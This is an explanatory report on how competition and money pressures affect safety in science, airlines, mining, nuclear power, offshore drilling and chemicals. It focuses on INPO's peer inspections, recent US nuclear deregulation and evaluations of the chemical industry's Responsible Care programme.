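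Important proteins may simply be harder to study. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that were assigned to map a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Unlike the competing teams, these groups spent more time on promising proteins. The quality of their work also fell as a project's promise rose, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition, which they estimate made scientists finish promising projects about four months sooner and lowered the quality of the work by 0.4 standard deviations.

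The two kinds of team may differ in other ways, so Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked scientists in several fields to imagine a project and randomly varied how much competition it faced. Those told that competition was intense expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These were answers about an imaginary project, but because competition was assigned at random, the result can't be explained by harder projects attracting more rivals.

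In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21 per cent fewer citations, so they still got most of the credit. Race models of AI development usually assume a much bigger gap between winning and losing. If scientists rush for a reward this small, companies competing for a whole market may rush more.

When competing teams rushed their structures, the later repairs cost more than slower work would have. About 35 per cent of these structures fell short of a proposed resolution standard for designing drugs. Later teams usually fixed them by repeating the work, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost of these repeats since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under broader assumptions.

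This study measures quality rather than safety, and a poor protein structure does not injure anyone. The scientists could release a flawed result and let others fix it, much as software companies do with minor faults. They might be more careful if a mistake could kill. But the study does isolate the pressure of competition, since none of these teams was going bankrupt and they rushed because someone else might finish first.

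### What a crash costs an airline

Customers can discipline a careless company by leaving it. Savage cites a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman of US crashes between 1960 and 1985, which found that the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's demand, or about 1 per cent of a year's. Wong and Yeh found that in Taiwan between 1981 and 1999, an airline lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months after a crash, a total of just over half a month's traffic. The true effect may be larger, because an airline may cut fares after a crash to win passengers back.

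An airline with yearly sales of $10 billion would lose roughly $80 million to $125 million at the American rate. If a crash killed 100 people, the deaths alone would amount to $1 billion of harm, using US policymakers' value of $10 million per life. The airline's loss from passengers' reactions would therefore equal only about a tenth of the harm. It would also have to pay compensation, replace the aircraft and perhaps accept higher insurance premiums, but passengers forget too quickly for their reactions to be much of a deterrent on their own.

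Crashes also appear to have only a limited long-term effect on share prices, according to Savage. Some airlines with notoriously bad records have had to shrink or close, but an otherwise respectable airline can expect most of its passengers to return within months of a crash.

Wong and Yeh also found that demand for other Taiwanese airlines fell temporarily by about 5 per cent after an accident. Some passengers must have switched to a rival, but more chose not to fly. This is a measured case of shared reputation, in which one company's accident damages the others. If the airline that crashed had a fifth of the market, its rivals together would lose almost as many passengers in a month as it did. They would have good reason to care about its maintenance, although each would prefer that someone else paid to check it.

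Dangerous workplaces may cost their owners more steadily. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6 per cent lower after its injury rate rose by one standard deviation. They put this at roughly $99,000 per injury, which would include lost production and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous jobs. They are cautious about the figure because bad management could cause both the injuries and the low value. If it is even roughly right, companies short of cash are cutting precautions that would have paid for themselves.

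### Where the findings agree and conflict

The studies of debt and airline profits suggest that money makes companies safer, but in American metal mines the effect depended on where the money came from. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used changes in world metal prices, which affect a mine's income for reasons outside its control. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. But when an event gave mines more cash without making their output more valuable, injuries fell.

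Higher prices give a mine more money to spend on safety, but they also increase the revenue it loses when miners spend an hour on precautions instead of digging. In the mines, the second effect was usually stronger. This helps to reconcile the findings. The tax cut that Cohn and Wardlaw studied gave companies cash but did not make an hour of production more valuable. The protein scientists were not short of money, but competition with a rival had made their time more valuable.

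Nuclear plants look like an exception, because an hour of their production was also very valuable, yet their safety improved. The difference may be that automatic systems or the regulator often shut down an unsafe reactor, while a mine or a laboratory can often carry on while people take risks. Competition therefore seems to favour safety where carelessness quickly interrupts production, and to harm it where carelessness speeds up the work.

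The evidence on airlines is harder to reconcile. According to Brigham Young University, a study by its researcher Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. They became about 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent that profits were above or below the target. This agrees well with Caskey and Ozel, since managers gain most from a small saving when it lets them reach the target, but it fits badly with the idea that airlines become more dangerous as they approach bankruptcy.

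Rose's model could not have revealed a reversal in the effect of profit, because it assumes that extra profit always moves the accident rate in the same direction. Rose's and Madsen's studies also cover different airlines in different decades. Rose's results suggest that regulators should inspect a failing airline more often, while Madsen's suggest that such an airline may already be among the safer ones.

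In these studies, financial strain or a looming target typically changes accident or injury rates by 5 to 15 per cent. Reason found a 42-fold difference in risk between the best and worst airlines, which is too large for ordinary swings in profit to explain. Nearly all the studies compare companies within one country and industry, so they don't measure the effects of what those companies share, including their regulator and technology. They also count injuries, fires and minor accidents far more often than disasters, and a disaster can happen while injury rates are falling, as BP's case showed.

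## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and the attempts to copy its self-policing

US nuclear operators changed their habits as a whole industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they set up their own body to inspect and grade them. Other industries have since considered copying it. Comparisons between companies reveal little about such industry-wide changes.

### What the accident showed

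Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant began draining from a reactor. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, a history hostile to the industry, describes how a faulty indicator light made the operators think the valve was closed. They shut off pumps that were shaking violently, which made the reactor drain faster, and part of the core melted. The owner had rushed the reactor into service on the last day of 1978, when waiting one more day would have cost it a $40 million tax break.

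Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, essentially the same failure occurred at the Davis-Besse plant. A shift supervisor there went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, says nobody told the rest of the industry about it. He argues that the Three Mile Island operators needed only to isolate the stuck valve. Officials told Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) covers the industry's response, that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

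President Carter's commission of inquiry called for strict government standards, but it also said the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They acted largely out of fear that an accident at one utility would hurt them all. Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The common fund for disaster claims also linked them financially.

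### How INPO works

The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and *Changing Business as Usual* sets out its routine as of 2010. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years:

1. The plant sends in data, which a team of about 20 inspectors analyses for two weeks.
2. The team spends two weeks at the plant, looking at operations, maintenance, engineering and training. It also watches the operators handle exercises in a simulator.
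3. The inspectors take a week to write their report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The owner replies with a plan to fix each problem. INPO follows weak plants more closely and can arrange help from other companies.
5. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website for the whole industry, without naming the plant.

About a third of INPO's inspectors are permanent staff, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other companies for a single inspection, so they do the same work as the people they inspect. INPO matches industry salaries, which government inspectorates rarely can. Devanney describes a manager at a university research reactor who planted an obvious, harmless error in his paperwork before each visit by the NRC, the federal regulator, so that its inspector would have something to find. An inspector with experience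 as an operator would be harder to satisfy that way.

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president shows the chief executives every site's grade in a private room.

| Grade | Share of sites, about 2010 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | INPO congratulates the plant at the conference dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | The grade stays in the room |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | The chief executive responsible for a 4 must explain it on the spot |
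| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shuts down |

One chief executive told Rees that the top performers at the session "puff up and get a big smile", while those with the lowest grades face a frank discussion of their problems (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). He called it "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because chief executives are competitive and hate to look worse than their peers.

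INPO at first sent its plant reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found them so tactful that the inspectors seemed to be "pulling their punches", because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said this made discussions of problems more candid. He had an interest in defending the practice, but the tactful wording of the earlier reports supports his claim.

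INPO also has power over its members through insurance. Nuclear owners insure their plants against damage and lost production through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff read the grades at INPO's offices, though they may not take copies, and the company charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. An owner that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none has tried. The grades also reflect the quality of training, which Shavell's work suggests an insurer would struggle to judge for itself.

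INPO still depends on the government for legal force, since only the NRC can order a plant to close. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it if it finds serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom

The first major test of INPO's power was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, where some employees were sleeping at work. They found that managers were unwilling to enforce standards and that head office gave little support for change. At a second inspection a year later, they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but inspectors still found many faults at a further inspection.

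The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, INPO convened a panel of industry figures, who condemned the plan and harshly criticised the company's senior management. In 1988 the company's board pushed top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

People in the industry cite this case as proof of INPO's influence, and it is remarkable that companies helped force out another company's leaders over safety. But letters, meetings and embarrassment had already failed for years. Taylor and Wolak leave out the government's shutdown order, which the Deepwater Horizon commission includes. The order matters because the idle reactor was costing Philadelphia Electric money, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. The panel's criticism might have achieved much less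 if the plant had been running.

### Why nuclear operators and not banks

The economists John Taylor and Frank Wolak compared nuclear power with banking because both industries can do enormous harm to outsiders and have government regulators. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks took extreme risks while regulators supervised them. Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not object, though it had the power to. The mortgage giant Fannie Mae cultivated politicians with favours such as finding jobs for their friends and relatives.

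Taylor and Wolak suggest three reasons why nuclear operators restrained one another and bankers did not. First, a disaster at one nuclear company threatens all the others. Second, this threat is credible because nuclear power has substitutes, and a frightened public can close every reactor and burn gas instead. Governments consider banking essential, so a banker can expect the industry to survive a crisis and may even expect a rescue. Third, regulators limited what a nuclear owner could charge, so taking a risk with the plant brought little extra profit, whereas a successful gamble could make a bank a fortune.

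The third condition has weakened since many states opened their electricity markets. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical wholesale prices at $50 to $60, which would give a 1,000-megawatt reactor a margin of around $40,000 an hour. In Texas, the price reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, the reactor would earn almost $3 million in an hour, about as much as in three ordinary days, which would give its owner a strong reason to postpone a shutdown. Hausman found that plants became safer after moving to competitive markets, which suggests that this temptation has not yet outweighed the benefits of good maintenance.

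Two industries are too few to show which of the three conditions matters, and Japan does not fit the theory neatly. An accident at one Japanese operator could also harm the others, as the closures debated after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 made clear. Yet Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, report that people had anticipated the possibility of such a tsunami and disregarded it. Shared risk gives companies a reason to monitor one another, but someone still has to organise the monitoring. Blandford and May regard a competent regulator, independent of the companies it oversees, as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

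The record of American electric utilities outside nuclear power supports the same conclusion. They opposed regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations and relied on a voluntary action plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. An ash spill did not threaten to close every coal plant in the country, and the industry had no equivalent of INPO to oversee how utilities handled ash.

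### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

American reactors performed better after 1979. In the early 1970s, they produced less than half of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. By 2010 they produced about 91 per cent. Taylor and Wolak cite a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after the accident and that the worst plants improved most. INPO's own index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004.

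The largest gains at the worst plants are what we would expect if INPO was shaming the laggards. But bad performers also tend to move towards the average without any help. Because every utility joined INPO, there is no group of similar plants outside it to serve as a comparison, and several other things changed in the same decades:

- Engineers standardised operating procedures, with help from a research institute that the utilities had set up earlier.
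- Larger companies took over from small ones. The number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012.
- Some states began to reward owners for keeping their plants running. Under a 1988 deal, for example, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price well above its running costs for all the power it could produce.
- Government regulation became much stricter after the accident, and the NRC hired 146 more inspectors.
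- Demand for electricity caught up with supply. Devanney, who admires INPO's inspectors, credits this with much of the rise in output in the 1980s.

The timing of the changes is some further evidence that INPO helped. According to The Nation, the NRC imposed far fewer fines by the late 1990s, after Congress had threatened its budget. Plant performance kept improving, so government pressure can't have been the only cause. But fines may also have fallen because better plants break fewer rules.

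The United States has had no major reactor accident since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. Downer cites worldwide rates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. At those rates, American plants would have had a 3 to 29 per cent chance of avoiding one. Their clean record suggests that they were safer than those rates imply, but it doesn't rule out luck.

### Offshore drilling as a test

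Offshore oil companies also risk rare disasters that can discredit their whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the government suspended deepwater drilling by companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Yet the industry had built nothing like INPO. Crews in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of a well in 79 reported accidents between 1996 and 2009.

Taylor and Wolak's other two conditions could explain why. The world cannot quickly replace oil, so governments are unlikely to close the industry for good. A company that finds oil faster can also keep most of the profit. In addition, the law limited a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill to $75 million in most cases, although the company had to pay the full cost of the clean-up.

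But the three conditions can't explain why, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both, and they sold the same product on the same world market. Drilling conditions and the mix of companies differ between the two regions, and deaths at work are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, as BP's record showed. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that regulation makes a large difference.

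After the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, Britain began requiring each operator to show in a "safety case" that it had identified its installation's hazards and could control them. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, spent years resisting a comparable requirement, although many companies in the Gulf already worked this way on their rigs in the North Sea and Canada. The institute also wrote the technical standards that the US government adopted as regulations, and an industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

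The commission recommended an INPO for oil but saw several obstacles. Nuclear operators run a few known designs at fixed sites, while oil companies keep moving to new places with new technology. Oil companies also fear that visiting inspectors would learn their commercial secrets, and the industry includes many small firms. Responsibility is divided even on a single rig, as the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains. The company that holds the lease hires a drilling contractor and many specialists, who often have different goals, safety practices and levels of training. But because the government controlled the seabed, it could have made membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling there, which gave it leverage it lacked over nuclear utilities.

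Above all, the commission wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, because a lobby group could not credibly police its own members. The industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 and made it part of the institute. The centre relies mainly on audits of its members' safety management systems, and has no equivalent of INPO's private grades or its influence over insurance. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing risk without finding out whether the crew on a particular rig uses it well. INPO's teams spend two weeks at each plant trying to learn how well its staff manage risk in practice.

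Oil companies did cooperate where the shared interest was more obvious. Four of them committed $1 billion to equipment that could cap a blown-out well. The commission was wary even of this, because after the Exxon Valdez disaster in 1989 the industry had promised to pay for research on spills, then let the promise lapse as memories faded.

### Was nuclear caution worth the cost?

Some critics think the nuclear industry became too careful. The Nation cites a 1995 study which found that the stricter safety regime after Three Mile Island had wiped out more than 90 per cent of the expected future profits of existing plants. Utilities cancelled plans for about 100 new plants because of their cost. These cancellations may have harmed public health, since coal plants may have been used instead. Blandford and May judge nuclear power to be safer overall than most other ways of generating electricity,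 even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Devanney considers INPO much better than the NRC at finding real faults, but he objects to its refusal to weigh cost against safety. INPO wants nuclear safety to be "the overriding priority", and he notes that its chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony in 2019 without mentioning cost. He also objects that INPO is a monopoly controlled by large utilities, which have no reason to welcome new competitors. He proposes that insurers rely on competing inspection firms, as they do in shipping. But Rasmussen found that competition for business weakened shipping inspections in the 1980s.

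Devanney doesn't estimate how many deaths nuclear caution prevented or caused, and new reactors are also expensive for other reasons, such as the difficulty of financing such large projects. INPO itself is fairly cheap, with a 2010 budget of $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so an inspection programme pays for itself if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every ten years. The rules for designing and building reactors are more likely to require precautions that cost too much.

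Other critics think INPO is not strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused it of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. In 2010 the group counted 14 near misses at American plants, all run by INPO members, and found inadequate training and faulty maintenance among the causes. Blandford and May argue that keeping the grades secret strikes a good balance, since plants' operating results are public. Secrecy does seem to have made the inspectors franker, but it also prevents people living near a plant from learning that it has a 4, and independent researchers from checking whether poor grades predict trouble.

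### Pressure to loosen the rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to approve reactors faster, cut its staff and rewrite many of its safety rules. The next month he fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken up for the agency's independence. The White House now reviews all the NRC's draft rules, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). ProPublica counted 443 departures from the agency and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026.

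Much of the pressure comes from investors in new reactor companies, who hope to sell power to AI data centres. ProPublica found that several of these companies saw drafts of the president's orders and could suggest changes. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". He also played down the need to prepare for rare disasters, saying that SpaceX had expected its first rockets to blow up. But nuclear operators have assumed for decades that one accident could put them all out of business, while a test rocket's explosion seldom turns the public against other rocket companies.

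The changes so far affect both old and new reactors:

- In March 2026 the NRC cut its routine inspections by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, as Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports.
- By 2028, plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own security, with the NRC observing.
- In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation.
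- In October it finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from government demonstration programmes.
- In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The Energy Department, which authorises experimental reactors, went further by secretly rewriting its safety rules and sharing them with the companies before publishing them in February 2026. It also abandoned the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. Officials have considered raising the legal limit for the public fivefold, which they estimated could cut the cost of some reactors by up to 5 per cent.

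Many nuclear experts wanted some of these changes. The NRC wrote its rules for huge water-cooled plants, and requiring a fence of a certain height makes little sense for a small reactor buried underground. Congress had already told the agency in 2024, with bipartisan support, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports a faster NRC but warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

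The case for fewer inspections rests on the industry's good record. The NRC (2026) said that the cuts reflected "high levels of industry safety performance", and its review found that some inspections took a lot of time and revealed very little. That may be true of the existing plants. But if an inspection keeps people careful, it will find few faults for as long as it continues. Rasmussen's theory of drift predicts that any harm from the cuts would take years to show.

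INPO matters more as the government steps back. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, says INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than his agency's. Every utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but the new companies are less keen to join. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the Energy Department's test programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman backs, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework. Even so, these companies have been building quickly. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that four small test reactors, including Aalo's, had achieved their first chain reactions by the president's deadline of 4 July. Oklo's followed by early August.

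A start-up with one test reactor has much less to lose than a utility with ten working plants, so it has less reason to accept costly oversight. If the start-up had a serious accident, the utilities would suffer too, although they had no say in how it ran its reactor. INPO was built for companies that already had plants to protect. Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whom to cover and at what price, so they may eventually push the newcomers to join, but most of these companies are still years away from selling electricity.

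There is no clear sign yet that the norm is failing among the established operators. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts safety complaints from people who work at each plant. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, complaints rose from one in 2022 to 12 in the first nine months of 2026, but most other plants with figures for every year had no more in those nine months than in all of 2025. Low numbers are reassuring only if workers still feel free to complain, and some of the NRC's own staff told ProPublica that they now hesitate to raise concerns that the industry or the White House would dislike.

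## Evaluations of voluntary safety programmes in the chemical industry

Chemical companies also began to police themselves after a disaster, but with much weaker checks than INPO's. On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and other estimates are as high as 20,000. A vice-president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that even an excellent record would not protect his company, because "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

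The American public already distrusted the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes in several industries and found that trade associations imposed such codes only where the public thought an industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

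The industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

American members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products. They contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

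Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, which nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but expelled nobody for this in the first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

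### Members and pollution

Responsible Care is unusually easy to evaluate because many chemical companies never joined and the US government has collected figures on factories' toxic releases since 1987. King and Lenox used these figures to study 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, up to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

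King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the decade, but this does not by itself show that the programme worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by 7 to 11 percentage points more among non-members than among members, depending on the statistical model. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

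Members also improved more slowly relative to the norm for their branch of the industry. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left the programme. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

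The comparison could still mislead if members differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. Companies that find pollution hard to reduce might join to get help, which would hide the programme's benefits. Members might also have reported their releases more honestly than other companies did. The output data were also poor. A plant whose production fell by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but some might have entered 8 or 80.

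Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. For example, if neighbours or local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change in Louisiana is more likely to be due to the programme. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

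Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no clear average effect on pollution per employee, though it did rule out a reduction of more than about 2 per cent. Neither version supports the idea that the programme reduced pollution.

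### Members and accidents

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. They counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, but members also ran larger plants in more polluting lines of work, so they might have had even more accidents without the programme.

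To estimate Responsible Care's effect on accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a law that required companies to install equipment to capture certain hazardous air pollutants. Companies that released a lot of these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care cost them little extra, and they joined more often. The method assumes that the law had no direct effect on accidents. This is reasonable because equipment that cleans exhaust does not stop a tank from exploding, but a company that rebuilds part of a plant to capture fumes may also replace unsafe machinery.

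The table shows the number of accidents per 100 plants each year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members without the programme, estimated | Members with the programme, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Related to the programme's codes or to process safety | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

By these estimates, the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a fall of 69 per cent. That is a very large effect for a programme without outside checks, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. The effect is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The model also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants.

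In the second row, the model predicts more accidents related to the codes or to process safety without the programme (6.70) than accidents of every kind (4.31). Both figures cannot be literally correct, since the first group is a subset of the second. The discrepancy can arise because each row is a separate estimate based on a small number of accidents.

Matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar records produced a lower estimate, that Responsible Care prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. At $26 million in property damage per accident, that implies savings of about $180 million a year across 1,037 plants, compared with about $800 million under the higher estimate. The lower estimate is easier to believe, but matching can't account for differences missing from the records. Responsible Care probably made members' plants somewhat safer, but the evidence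 for this is weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce their pollution.

### Why the two results can both be true

An accident is expensive for the company that has it, but routine pollution mostly harms other people. During these years, the law also did not restrict some of the chemicals that companies had to report. A company's own losses, the D in Savage's model, were therefore large for accidents and small for many toxic releases, so members had much more to gain from keeping their promises on safety than their promises on pollution.

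Improving safety also cost less than cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that senior managers can prevent accidents by paying attention and correcting mistakes, and that workers will cooperate because they are the ones in danger. Responsible Care encouraged this attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and by bringing them together at regional meetings, where leading companies put pressure on those that had fallen behind. Cutting pollution often requires a company to redesign its production process or buy new equipment, so pressure at these meetings was more likely to lead a chief executive to order a safety review than to rebuild a factory.

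A voluntary programme can therefore help companies do what is already in their interest, including things their managers had neglected, but it is much less likely to make them pay for benefits to strangers. Evidence from outside the chemical industry is mixed. Barnett and King cite studies of an environmental programme for ski resorts in the western United States, which found no measurable improvement among its members. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that other researchers have found some voluntary pollution programmes quite effective.

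### Protecting the industry's reputation

Barnett and King asked whether Responsible Care had protected chemical companies from one another's accidents. They studied 735 publicly traded companies and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. For each accident, they measured how far other chemical companies' share prices moved over the next five days, compared with the movement expected from the wider market. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

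Before Bhopal, an average accident at one chemical company cost others in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their market value. The loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the programme began.

Barnett and King tested whether investors had become calmer because memories of Bhopal were fading, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. They also found that in the 1980s, accidents at the trade association's members did more damage to other companies than accidents elsewhere, and that this extra damage disappeared once Responsible Care was in place.

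Barnett and King's explanation is that members had become better at communicating with the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice service. After touring an Exxon plant in his city, one city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

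The programme may have protected the industry's reputation whether or not members behaved better. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen who share a fishery. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to actually protect the fish, because they will go hungry if the stock collapses. Chemical companies were protecting the public's opinion of them, and they could do that by changing what people believed about chemical plants.

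This success may have weakened companies' reason to police one another. Nuclear operators inspect each other because they expect an accident at one plant to hurt them all. If good public relations protect a chemical company from most of the harm a rival's accident would do to it, the company has less reason to care how its rivals run their plants.

### Free riders and companies that want the badge

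Barnett and King found that members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did. A company could therefore free-ride by staying out, since it would pay nothing and still benefit from the industry's better reputation. A member could also free-ride by signing the codes and then doing little. It would still benefit from the reputation that came with membership, as long as outsiders could not tell it from a diligent member.

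A programme can survive free riding. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from supporting the programme even if others contribute nothing. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), Lenox found evidence that chemical companies took part to maintain an institution that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members. Large companies may also press their suppliers to join, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

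Another problem is that membership is most valuable to companies with poor performance to hide. After an accident, a member can point to the programme as proof that it took safety seriously. If the programme cannot keep poor performers out, they may join for this protection, and the public can then learn very little from a company's membership. King and Lenox's data fit this account, since members polluted more than their peers in 1990, and so did the companies that joined over the next six years.

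But most members can't have joined the trade association for the Responsible Care badge, because 126 companies in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier sample already belonged in 1988, the year before it adopted the programme. They had presumably joined for its lobbying and other services. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left. Instead, it seems that the association already had many heavy polluters among its members and gave them all the badge without first making them improve.

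The earlier version of the pollution study also suggests that the dirtiest plants were not the worst free riders. The programme's effect on pollution was worse at cleaner plants, and some of the dirtiest may have improved a little. Companies with respectable records may have felt that membership was enough, while those with the worst records faced some pressure from their peers.

### Outside checks and legal pressure

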